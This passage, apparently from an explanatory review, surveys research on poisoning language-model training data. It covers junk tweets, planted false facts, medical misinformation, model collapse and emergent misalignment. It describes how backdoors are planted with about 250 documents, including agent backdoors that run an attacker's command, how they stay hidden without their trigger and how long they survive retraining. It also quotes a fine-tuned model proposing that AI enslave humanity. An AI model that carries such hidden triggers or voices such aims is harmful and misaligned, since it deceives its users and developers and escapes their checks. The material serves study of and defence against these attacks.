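where A and B are constants. The best threshold balances the two terms. Setting τ^(−(q − 1)) equal to ετ gives τ = ε^(−1/q), and the error is then proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q). With q = 4, the exponent is 1.5. As q grows and extreme values become rarer, it approaches the smooth theory's 2. The proof for smooth losses does not apply here, because the best threshold keeps rising without limit as the poison rate approaches zero.

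When data are scarce compared with the number of parameters, the exponent becomes q/(q + 2), which is always below 1. Many parameters then depend on only a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can outweigh them. With q = 2, cutting the poison to a hundredth would still leave a tenth of the damage. Simulations of the simplified model agreed with both formulas. Halder and colleagues therefore warn that the power law they found in language models may not hold at very low poison rates.

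The link between this solvable model and real language models depends on hypotheses. Nobody sets a threshold like τ in pretraining, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training has a similar effect. Parameters change quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply and slowly where it is nearly flat, so a run of limited length leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned. With further training, the model would learn more in those directions from both the clean text and the poison. If the nearly flat directions follow a suitable power law, the balance between these two effects could produce a fractional exponent.

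They offer measurements of those flat directions from a model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. They also have to make assumptions about how the clean signal and the poison's influence are spread across the directions, and to assume that training stops near the point where the two effects balance. They say experiments have not yet confirmed several of these assumptions, and present their account as a plausible mechanism.

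Some of the results may have a simpler explanation. For a fixed length of training, the paper's formula for the damage in language models is a sum of terms proportional to ε and ε², where ε is the poison rate, and over a limited range such a sum can look like a fractional power. For example, if the damage D is ε + 10ε², raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% raises D from 0.011 to 0.2, or about 18 times, as a power law with exponent 1.26 would. But if both terms are positive, damage must grow at least in proportion to ε, so this can't explain the exponents below 1 in the smaller models.

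### Lost clean text and interference

Noise can harm a model in two ways. It uses up training steps that would otherwise have gone to clean text, and it can change parameters that the model needs for clean text. A developer can make up for the lost steps by training longer, but the harm from the changed parameters might remain.

Ru and colleagues separated the effect of the noise itself from the effect of training less on clean text. They first compared models trained for the same total number of steps. In that comparison, the model with 20% noise had gone through the clean text only about 20 times, compared with 25 for the clean model. They then compared models trained for the same number of steps on clean text. The gap in loss was smaller in this second comparison, so lost training on clean text accounts for part of the original 0.2% and 1% gaps.

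Between 50,000 and 100,000 steps, the loss of the larger clean model, with 774 million parameters, fell from 2.89 to 2.82. As a rough estimate, missing 5% of the clean text should raise the loss by about 0.005 at that pace. The measured gaps were 0.03 at 50,000 steps and 0.01 at 100,000. The rest could come from interference, rounding, or chance differences between two runs.

Halder and colleagues kept the total number of tokens equal, so every poisoned token replaced a clean one, and they did not report a comparison with equal amounts of clean text. Their D therefore combines the harm from losing clean text with the harm from interference. At low poison rates, losing twice as much clean text should do about twice as much harm, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The exponents near 1 early in training are consistent with most of the damage at that stage coming from lost clean text. A later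 rise above 1 would need another explanation, and interference is an obvious candidate.

The results of the two studies are broadly compatible, even though one used random tokens and the other used random bytes after a fixed message. In Ru and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of noise from 5% to 20% made the increase in loss about five times as large. If the increase follows a power law, the exponent is about 1.2, but because both loss figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 1 to 1.4.

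## What junk and false text do to reasoning and knowledge

A model can recognise random noise from only a few tokens, so it can learn the noise with little effect on its other predictions. Readable bad text is harder to separate from good text because it uses the same words, appears in the same places and answers the same questions. A model may therefore repeat what it learned from bad text when someone asks an ordinary question.

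Bayes' rule illustrates the difference between false text and random noise. Suppose a corpus has many sentences that begin "The capital of France is", and 5% of them end with "Marseille". The opening words are equally likely in the true and false sentences, so the odds that a sentence is false stay at 1 to 19. A model's best prediction is to give "Marseille" a probability of 0.05 every time. With random noise, one ordinary word cut the same odds by a factor of about 2,500.

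Junk is somewhere in between. If each token of a clickbait post is 10% more likely in clickbait than in good writing, the odds that the text is clickbait rise by a factor of about 7 (1.1²⁰) after 20 tokens and about 14,000 after 100. A model could recognise a long piece of clickbait, but many social media posts are too short to give it much evidence.

A thousand passages that name Marseille all shift the same probabilities in the same direction, while random tokens do not. Junk may also take up model capacity that could have stored useful facts.

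### Training on tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how junk affects existing models by continuing the pretraining of four of them on posts from Twitter, now X. The largest was Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 8 billion parameters. The others were Alibaba's Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts, with instructions to treat clickbait, conspiracy theories, misinformation and superficial lifestyle content as junk. This definition therefore mixes junk with some false text. The model's labels agreed with human ones 76% of the time.

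Under the engagement definition, the control posts came to only 1.22 million tokens, about as much text as nine ordinary books, so the researchers used about the same amount of junk. Because junk posts are so short, it took more than 40,000 of them to match fewer than 12,200 control posts. After training each model on the tweets, the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 instructions with responses so that it could follow the test questions.

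They also trained Llama 3 on mixtures of junk and control posts. The table gives its scores on two tests. ARC-Challenge has grade-school science questions, which the model answered after being asked to reason step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long input, in this case 4,096 tokens.

| Training posts | ARC, junk by engagement | RULER, junk by engagement | ARC, junk by quality | RULER, junk by quality |
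|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Training the model on popular, short posts lowered its score on science questions by 15 points compared with training it on the control posts. The drop was much larger on some long-input tasks. On one that requires tracking the values of variables, the score fell from 86.3 to 22.4.

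Models trained on 20% junk scored almost the same as those trained on none. When popular posts made up half of the training text, the long-input score was almost 10 points lower, but low-quality posts did little damage even at 80%. Differences of two or three points may mean little, since the paper's appendix gives the engagement control model a science score of 74.9 instead of 72.1.

Even at its worst, the model scored 57% on the science questions, well above the 25% or so expected from guessing. Llama 3 was also the most sensitive of the four models. Across all four, Xing and colleagues report standardised differences of more than 0.3 in reasoning and long-input tests, conventionally at least a small effect. Training on popular posts also made the models more likely to follow harmful instructions, but that is a change in behaviour rather than a loss of reasoning.

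### Skipped steps

Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort Llama 3's wrong answers on the science test by type of error. The most common was answering without any reasoning, which happened in 84% of the failures after training on popular posts. Other answers set out a plan but skipped some of the steps. The researchers call this "thought-skipping" and suggest that training on short, attention-seeking posts leads a model to respond briefly.

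Missing reasoning also appeared in more than 70% of the comparison models' failures, so junk made an existing weakness more common.

If training on junk had only made the model's answers shorter, prompting it to reason might fix the problem. The researchers tested this by having the model, Llama 3, criticise and revise its own answers. It skipped fewer reasoning steps but made more errors overall. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, six rounds reduced the skipping to about the original model's level. But GPT-4o-mini also corrected errors of logic and fact, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Llama 3's own reasoning.

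Post length explains only part of the damage. When the researchers selected posts by length alone, the short ones lowered the science score by 10.0 points compared with the long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, the popular posts lowered it by 16.6 points compared with the ignored ones. On long inputs, length mattered slightly more than popularity. The models trained on the text of the posts, so popular posts must have differed from ignored ones in wording or subject matter, but the experiment doesn't identify how.

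### How much retraining repaired

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model that had trained only on popular posts. They increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, so that the model saw 4.8 times as many instruction tokens as junk tokens. In other runs, they continued pretraining it on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text before the instruction tuning. The extra instruction tuning helped more than the web text, but neither restored the model's original performance.

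Repair recovered very little of the loss on science questions, where the best repaired models scored 17.3 points below the original, compared with 20 points before repair. On long inputs, it recovered more than half of the loss, reducing the gap from 23 points to 9.

Part of the remaining gap may not be due to junk. The control posts alone had lowered the science score by 5 points, so a control model with the same extra instruction tuning would be a fairer comparison than the original model. The clean web text was also only about as long as 18 books. The developers of Olmo 3 used about 40,000 times as much in the stage between its main pretraining and post-training. Xing and colleagues showed that the damage remains after a modest repair, but a developer could attempt a far larger one.

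The researchers call the work a pilot study and don't establish whether other platforms or kinds of data would have the same effect. They report that the decline also occurred with smaller training steps and in larger models. But all the models had already finished pretraining and then trained only on tweets. The 1.22 million tokens of junk would be about one part in 12 million of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. The experiment is most relevant to a company that updates a finished model with a stream of social media posts.

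### Replacing a fact

A finished model can also lose particular facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only passages about 52 well-established facts. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic writing. The researchers chose a plausible false alternative for each fact, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 8 for the square root of 49, and varied the share of passages that gave the false answer.

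They measured what they call a belief by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer)

If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.2, ΔLL is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative value means that the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The researchers also had the models write free-form answers, and counted an answer as ambiguous if it matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

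When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or 100% were. The 7-billion-parameter model was the worst affected, at about 64%. The abstract gives more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90% and 100%.

The share of ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the models were not simply becoming less certain. In one case with 10% false passages, 64% of the answers were correct and 8% were false. About 11% of the unambiguous answers were therefore false, close to the share in the training text. The loss rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, as in the example of Woolf and Forster, so we would expect roughly this result if the new passages had largely replaced the model's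 earlier knowledge.

Models often kept preferring the correct answer for a long stretch of training, then switched abruptly. When a model was trained only on false passages, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this to about 100,000 tokens, but their stated step size of 1,024 tokens makes it about a million. Each step used four sequences. If each sequence held one passage and the passages were spread evenly over the facts, the model had seen about 77 false passages per fact by then. Some answers had already flipped after 100 steps, or about eight false passages per fact on the same assumptions.

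The false answers carried over only partly to other languages. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they more often gave an answer that was neither the correct one nor the false one. This is a limited form of isolation by context, and it isn't very useful because the models still lost correct answers in Russian.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the researchers also used a method called the logit lens to estimate which answer each layer favoured. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in the last dozen or so of its 36 layers. When asked about the fastest animal, the model favoured the cheetah through most of the layers and switched to the tiger near the end.

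Replacing some of the poisoned model's internal values with those of a clean model restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This does not prove that the poisoned model still stored the correct fact, because values copied into a late layer may largely carry over the clean model's answer.

### Reasons for false answers

Churina and colleagues also gave the poisoned models their own false answers and asked them to explain the reasoning. Early in training, the explanations were usually fluent. One model wrote that helium's atomic number was 4 because its nucleus had four protons. Another justified 5 × 6 = 25 by writing that adding 5 to itself six times gives 25.

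The helium answer is false but consistent, since an atom with four protons would have atomic number 4. The multiplication answer contradicts the method the model gives for calculating it. A test that only counted wrong answers would score both the same.

With more training, the models kept giving false answers, but their explanations often stopped making sense. When asked to explain why Marseille was the capital of France, one model asked for advice about which neighbourhood to stay in. Another just repeated "5 × 6 = 25". Some explanations broke down as early as step 300. Churina and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the model losing what it had learned about following instructions. The request for travel tips also resembles the forum and social media posts in the training data, so the model may have been continuing in the style it had learned most recently.

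### Worse common sense, better logic

The same models had mixed results on tests unrelated to the 52 facts. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking a model to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a short description. BBEH Logic contains formal logic problems. The scores below are percentages, averaged over several points during training.

| Model | False passages | HellaSwag | BBEH Logic |
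|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None (original model) | 52.9% | 86.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 10% | 37.9% | 80.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 40.8% | 80.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | None (original model) | 57.9% | 47.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 10% | 31.4% | 77.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 36.5% | 78.0% |

The larger model became much worse at common sense, as measured by HellaSwag, and apparently much better at logic. Its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, hardly changed. Calling the model irrational because of its HellaSwag score would leave the apparent gain in logic unexplained.

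Churina and colleagues attribute both changes to the false passages, but their own results give reason to doubt this. If the false passages were the cause, a larger share of them should have had a larger effect. Yet HellaSwag scores fell further with 10% false passages than with 100%, and the larger model's logic scores were almost the same at both levels. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on true passages only, and by the later stages it had lost 15 to 17 points on HellaSwag, compared with an average of 12 to 16 for the poisoned models of that size. Much of the damage to common sense therefore seems to come from training at length on a few dozen facts, whether or not the passages are true.

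The 7-billion-parameter model had no such comparison with true passages. Its original logic score was also surprisingly low, nearly 40 points below the smaller model's. Continued training may have improved how it answered questions, for example by getting it to respond in the expected format, without making it better at logic.

### Medical falsehoods at very small doses

Tweets and false facts had these effects when they made up much or all of the later training data, but medical misinformation can have a measurable effect even as a tiny part of the original pretraining data. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) trained models on The Pile after replacing some of its text with false medical articles. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training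 data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

The models had 1.3 or 4 billion parameters. The larger ones trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% of their training data was about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of the length the researchers used. For some of the smaller models, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens.

To measure harm, the researchers gave the models the name of a medical concept followed by a word such as "risks" or "treatment", and let them continue the text. They then reviewed by hand hundreds of the resulting passages from both poisoned and clean models. A chatbot is fine-tuned before anyone asks it about medicine, which could reduce the effect. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean data, most of the preference for the favoured companies disappeared.

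Standard tests did not reliably detect the problem. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an article on how hospitals should oversee these systems, cites a finding that corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. Alber and colleagues used several sets of medical questions, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. If ten of those questions concerned the poisoned subject, and poisoning changed the model's answers to all ten from right to wrong, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Small models may also do so badly on licensing exams that poisoning could not lower their scores much.

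Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking the model's output. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, each linking two medical concepts. A program then searches for each claim in a database of 416,302 known relationships and flags those without a match as potentially harmful. This can catch a falsehood before it reaches a patient, but it leaves the model unchanged. It could also flag a correct claim that is too new to be in the database.

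The researchers also assessed how open each part of The Pile was to tampering when it was collected. They classed general web pages, GitHub, video subtitles and some discussion sites as vulnerable, and the book collections as stable. One book collection, Project Gutenberg, contained only literature published before 1919, and another came from a file-sharing site that was usually open only by invitation. An attacker would therefore have found it easier to poison this corpus through the web than through books, although most of its medical terms came from medical journals and abstracts.

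### Common and rare facts

A poison rate of 0.001% sounds too small to matter, but most of the other 99.999% of the text has nothing to do with the poisoned subject. If a corpus contains n correct statements about something and m false ones that look no different, matching their proportions means giving the false answer a probability of

m / (n + m)

Suppose an attacker adds 200 false statements about a fact to the corpus. The false answer gets a probability of 0.2% if the corpus has 100,000 correct statements of that fact, and 80% if it has only 50. The calculation counts only statements about that fact, so adding a trillion tokens about other subjects would not help.

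Alber and colleagues found that medical terms vary widely in how often they appear in The Pile. Words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. A model trained on a false claim about an obscure drug would therefore see fewer correct passages that contradict it.

This argument rests on how the loss works, and it assumes that the model still sees correct statements of a fact during training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues trained models on new passages without the correct statements from the original corpus, and found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. A common fact no longer had thousands of correct statements to counteract the new passages, so it lost the advantage that the formula describes. Their result suggests that being widely known protects a fact while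 the model is still seeing correct statements about it, but not necessarily when a developer updates the model on a narrow set of new text.

Real networks are unlikely to follow the formula exactly. A model can use related knowledge, such as what other drugs of the same type do, to make a rare falsehood less likely. It can also fail to learn a correct statement it has seen only a few times. The formula is most useful for comparing how much poison an attacker would need for different facts.

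### When models train on their own output

Rare facts can also disappear without an attacker. As people publish more text written by language models, later models may train on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the possible result, model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a process in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data. This can happen even if the text isn't gibberish, junk or false.

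Sampling alone can cause the loss. Suppose one in 1,000 documents in a corpus mentions a rare fact, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn the fact, and neither can the models after it. Common facts are much more likely to survive, because a large sample almost always includes them. This is why rare cases disappear and the output becomes less diverse with each generation, as *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Mistakes can also build up, since one model's errors enter the next one's training data.

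Training on model output does not always make a model worse. The same paper describes Self-Instruct, in which a model expanded 175 example tasks into about 52,000 instructions. Training on these instructions reportedly raised scores on an instruction-following test by 33 percentage points. In another method, STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, and the developers train it further only on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The known answers provide an outside check, which repeated training on unfiltered output lacks.

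Keeping the original data in the training set also limits the loss in the sampling example. If every new model trains on the 1,000 original documents and 1,000 written by the previous model, the rare fact always appears in at least one of the 2,000 documents. Its share may be half what it was, but each new model has another chance to learn it. That share continues to shrink if the developer keeps adding model output without adding more real text.

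## Hidden triggers planted with a few hundred documents

Attackers create backdoors by planting a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus. A false claim about an obscure drug still competes with a few correct statements, but nothing competes with a unique phrase, so the attacker decides what the model learns to write after it. Earlier research on pretraining had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested.

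### Four sizes and 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, so the larger models also trained on more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all.

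Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by an odd word that served as the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers tested for this by having the models continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is noticeably degraded by then.

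The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate values read from the curves in a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude and is one of the organisations behind the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity after the trigger, late in training |
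|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 420,000 tokens are about as much text as three ordinary books. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed the same 0.0035% as the smallest, or about 5,400 documents.

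The number 250 is not special. The researchers did not test any totals between 100 and 250, and in the runs with 500 documents, the backdoor began to appear after the model had seen between 100 and 250 of them.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

The formula for rare facts, m / (n + m), partly explains this. If gibberish follows the trigger in m poisoned passages and the trigger never occurs in clean text, n is zero and the probability of gibberish is 1, however large the corpus is.

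One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the trigger, although that reasoning implies that one should be. A network changes only slightly at each training step, so it needs many examples to learn the pattern. The clean text between poisoned documents also trains the model to follow one sensible sentence with another, which could weaken what it has learned about the trigger. In the largest model's training data, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next, compared with 48 million for the smallest.

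Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this by learning from fewer examples, but they base the idea on earlier research and did not test it separately. In their main runs, model size and the amount of clean text increased together, so more clean text might have weakened the backdoor while greater size strengthened it, or neither might have mattered much.

The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text are more direct evidence, because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while the model stayed the same size. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Anthropic's curves also fit the idea that larger models learn faster. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

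The researchers also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on, though the attack needed more of them when many fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of training steps that include some poison. In ordinary pretraining, a few hundred scattered documents would rarely share a batch, so the number of poisoned steps would be almost the same as the number of poisoned documents.

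Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted an equation to the results:

success rate = (2 / N)^(0.9^m)

Here N is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the same success rate when N grows from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker needs k more poisoned examples, where

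0.9^k = log 500 ÷ log 50,000 ≈ 0.57

This gives a k of about five, so a hundred times as much data would require only about five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that many other equations could fit the same results, so the exact number means little.

### Normal behaviour without the trigger

Press coverage made the finding sound much stronger than it was. AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* is subtitled "250 Documents Can Permanently Corrupt Any AI Model". The Independent's headline, "ChatGPT and other AI models can be 'poisoned' to spew gibberish", leaves out the trigger. The researchers did not poison the pretraining data of ChatGPT or Gemini. The only commercial model in their experiments was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they poisoned through fine-tuning.

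Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. For example, the 13-billion-parameter model continued the start of a medical paper with a fluent sentence about drug doses for patients with organ damage. When the trigger followed the same opening, the model produced a jumble of words and symbols from several languages.

Normal perplexity does not prove that a model's reasoning is intact, and the team did not report reasoning tests for these 72 models. They did test a Pythia model with the German backdoor, and it scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard benchmarks, which included science questions, logic and common sense. The benchmarks did not test for contradictory judgements, but nothing in the results suggests that 250 documents make a model generally irrational.

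General degradation depends on the poison rate, because the corrupted text has to change predictions that a huge amount of clean text supports. Halder and colleagues found that this damage roughly follows a power law, and they deliberately used larger shares of poison than researchers use for backdoors. If damage were proportional to the rate, and a 10% rate raised perplexity by 10%, a rate of 0.00016% would raise a perplexity of 10 to only 10.000016. We can therefore infer little from the 250-document result about a campaign like Poison Fountain, if the faulty code it spreads has no common trigger.

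### Nonsense kept behind a cue

A backdoor isolates the corrupted behaviour by context, with the trigger serving the same purpose as the unusual heading in the Woolf and Forster example. Training on the poisoned documents rewards gibberish after the trigger, while training on the clean text penalises it everywhere else.

Souly and colleagues tested this separation by giving the Pythia models phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German for these phrases too. Further training on clean data quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the success rate for the real trigger fell much more slowly. For a time, this made the backdoor more selective and harder to find by accident.

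The separation between triggered and normal behavior helps the attacker, because the developer does not know which phrase to test. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, but wrote it no more often than clean models did when the trigger was absent.

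An opponent of AI could use such a trigger to make a model fail on particular pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could put it on their own websites, so that a chatbot would produce nonsense when it retrieved one of their pages. The model would still work normally on everyone else's pages.

The same study also planted false comparisons without a trigger, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. Poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to prefer the planted answers, even after later training. Because these falsehoods needed no trigger, they could affect anyone who asked about the subject. They would also be easier to find, since a tester would only have to ask the right question.

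A trigger can be a property of the input rather than an odd phrase. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes research by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger was the input's length, so a long conversation could set off the backdoor without the user typing anything unusual. How well the bad behaviour stays isolated therefore depends on how rarely the trigger occurs in ordinary use.

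### Survival through later training

Clean fine-tuning data will rarely contain the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to directly change how a model responds to it. But the model uses the same parameters for other text, and changing them for that text can also weaken the backdoor, so it is hard to predict whether a backdoor will last.

The German backdoor faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In another experiment, they placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, but it almost never worked after about 100,000 clean examples.

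Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the models that had the German backdoor on examples of German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, a larger set reduced it almost to zero. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about it might not think to include them. The researchers did not train the 72 models with the gibberish backdoor any further, so they did not establish whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot.

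Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning on instructions and preferences, even when the poison rate was only 0.001%, or about a million tokens. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive, although the trigger often made the answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn this more complicated behaviour. Safety training may also have removed it, since it teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests.

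More recent experiments plant backdoors that trigger actions instead of text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. These agents ran commands on a computer. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. This later training included instructions, preferences and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the computer.

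The researchers tried two triggers, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it and a kind of ordinary text that could already be in the user's request. The table gives the share of test tasks in which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
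| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are much higher than the chance that any single attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of producing the command, it would appear at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of tasks. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent might meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

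Most of the backdoor's strength survived the later stages of training. For the largest model, the success rate with ordinary text as the trigger was 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. With the rare string as the trigger, it fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Tests without the trigger showed almost no sign of a problem. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. The finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without a trigger.

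The largest model needed about 500,000 poisoned documents to reach 92.7%. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% for a similar run with the full amount. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment but produced only a weak backdoor, so the number needed seems to depend on what the model has to learn. Both runs used the same total amount of training text, so they cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered more.

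Results also vary for backdoors planted after pretraining. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning of agents with 3 to 30 billion parameters cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7–20%. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what remained. The backdoor triggered by input length still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training disabled a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time. Backdoors are therefore not always permanent, but a developer can't count on ordinary training to remove them.

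Larger models do not always retain more of the poison. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with comments favouring one company over another, about 40% of the effect remained after fine-tuning in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Those comments had no trigger, so fine-tuning may have affected the planted preference more directly than it would affect a backdoor.

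### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Experiments that plant backdoors during pretraining have been run at a far smaller scale than the training of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 23 times as many tokens as the largest model in the 250-document study. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through that much text, they would be about 24 billion tokens apart. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, so a few hundred could plausibly still be enough. But Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

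*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about data theft, which requires an agent to find the right information and send it somewhere. Success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to do that. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with every increase in model size. But their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and they don't know how poison would fare in the extra stage of high-quality training that many developers now add after pretraining.

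All these experiments also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. An attacker on the open web would first have to get them crawled and past the filters, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them. Filters that remove gibberish would probably catch many documents like those in the 250-document study. They would be less useful against the poison in the agent experiments, much of which was fluent technical prose.

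## When corruption spreads beyond its own subject

A trigger can confine planted behaviour to a few inputs, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's answers on subjects outside those examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it emergent misalignment, and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as encouraging users to break the law.

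### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humanity. According to a Japanese summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Nature Asia also reports that the effect appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

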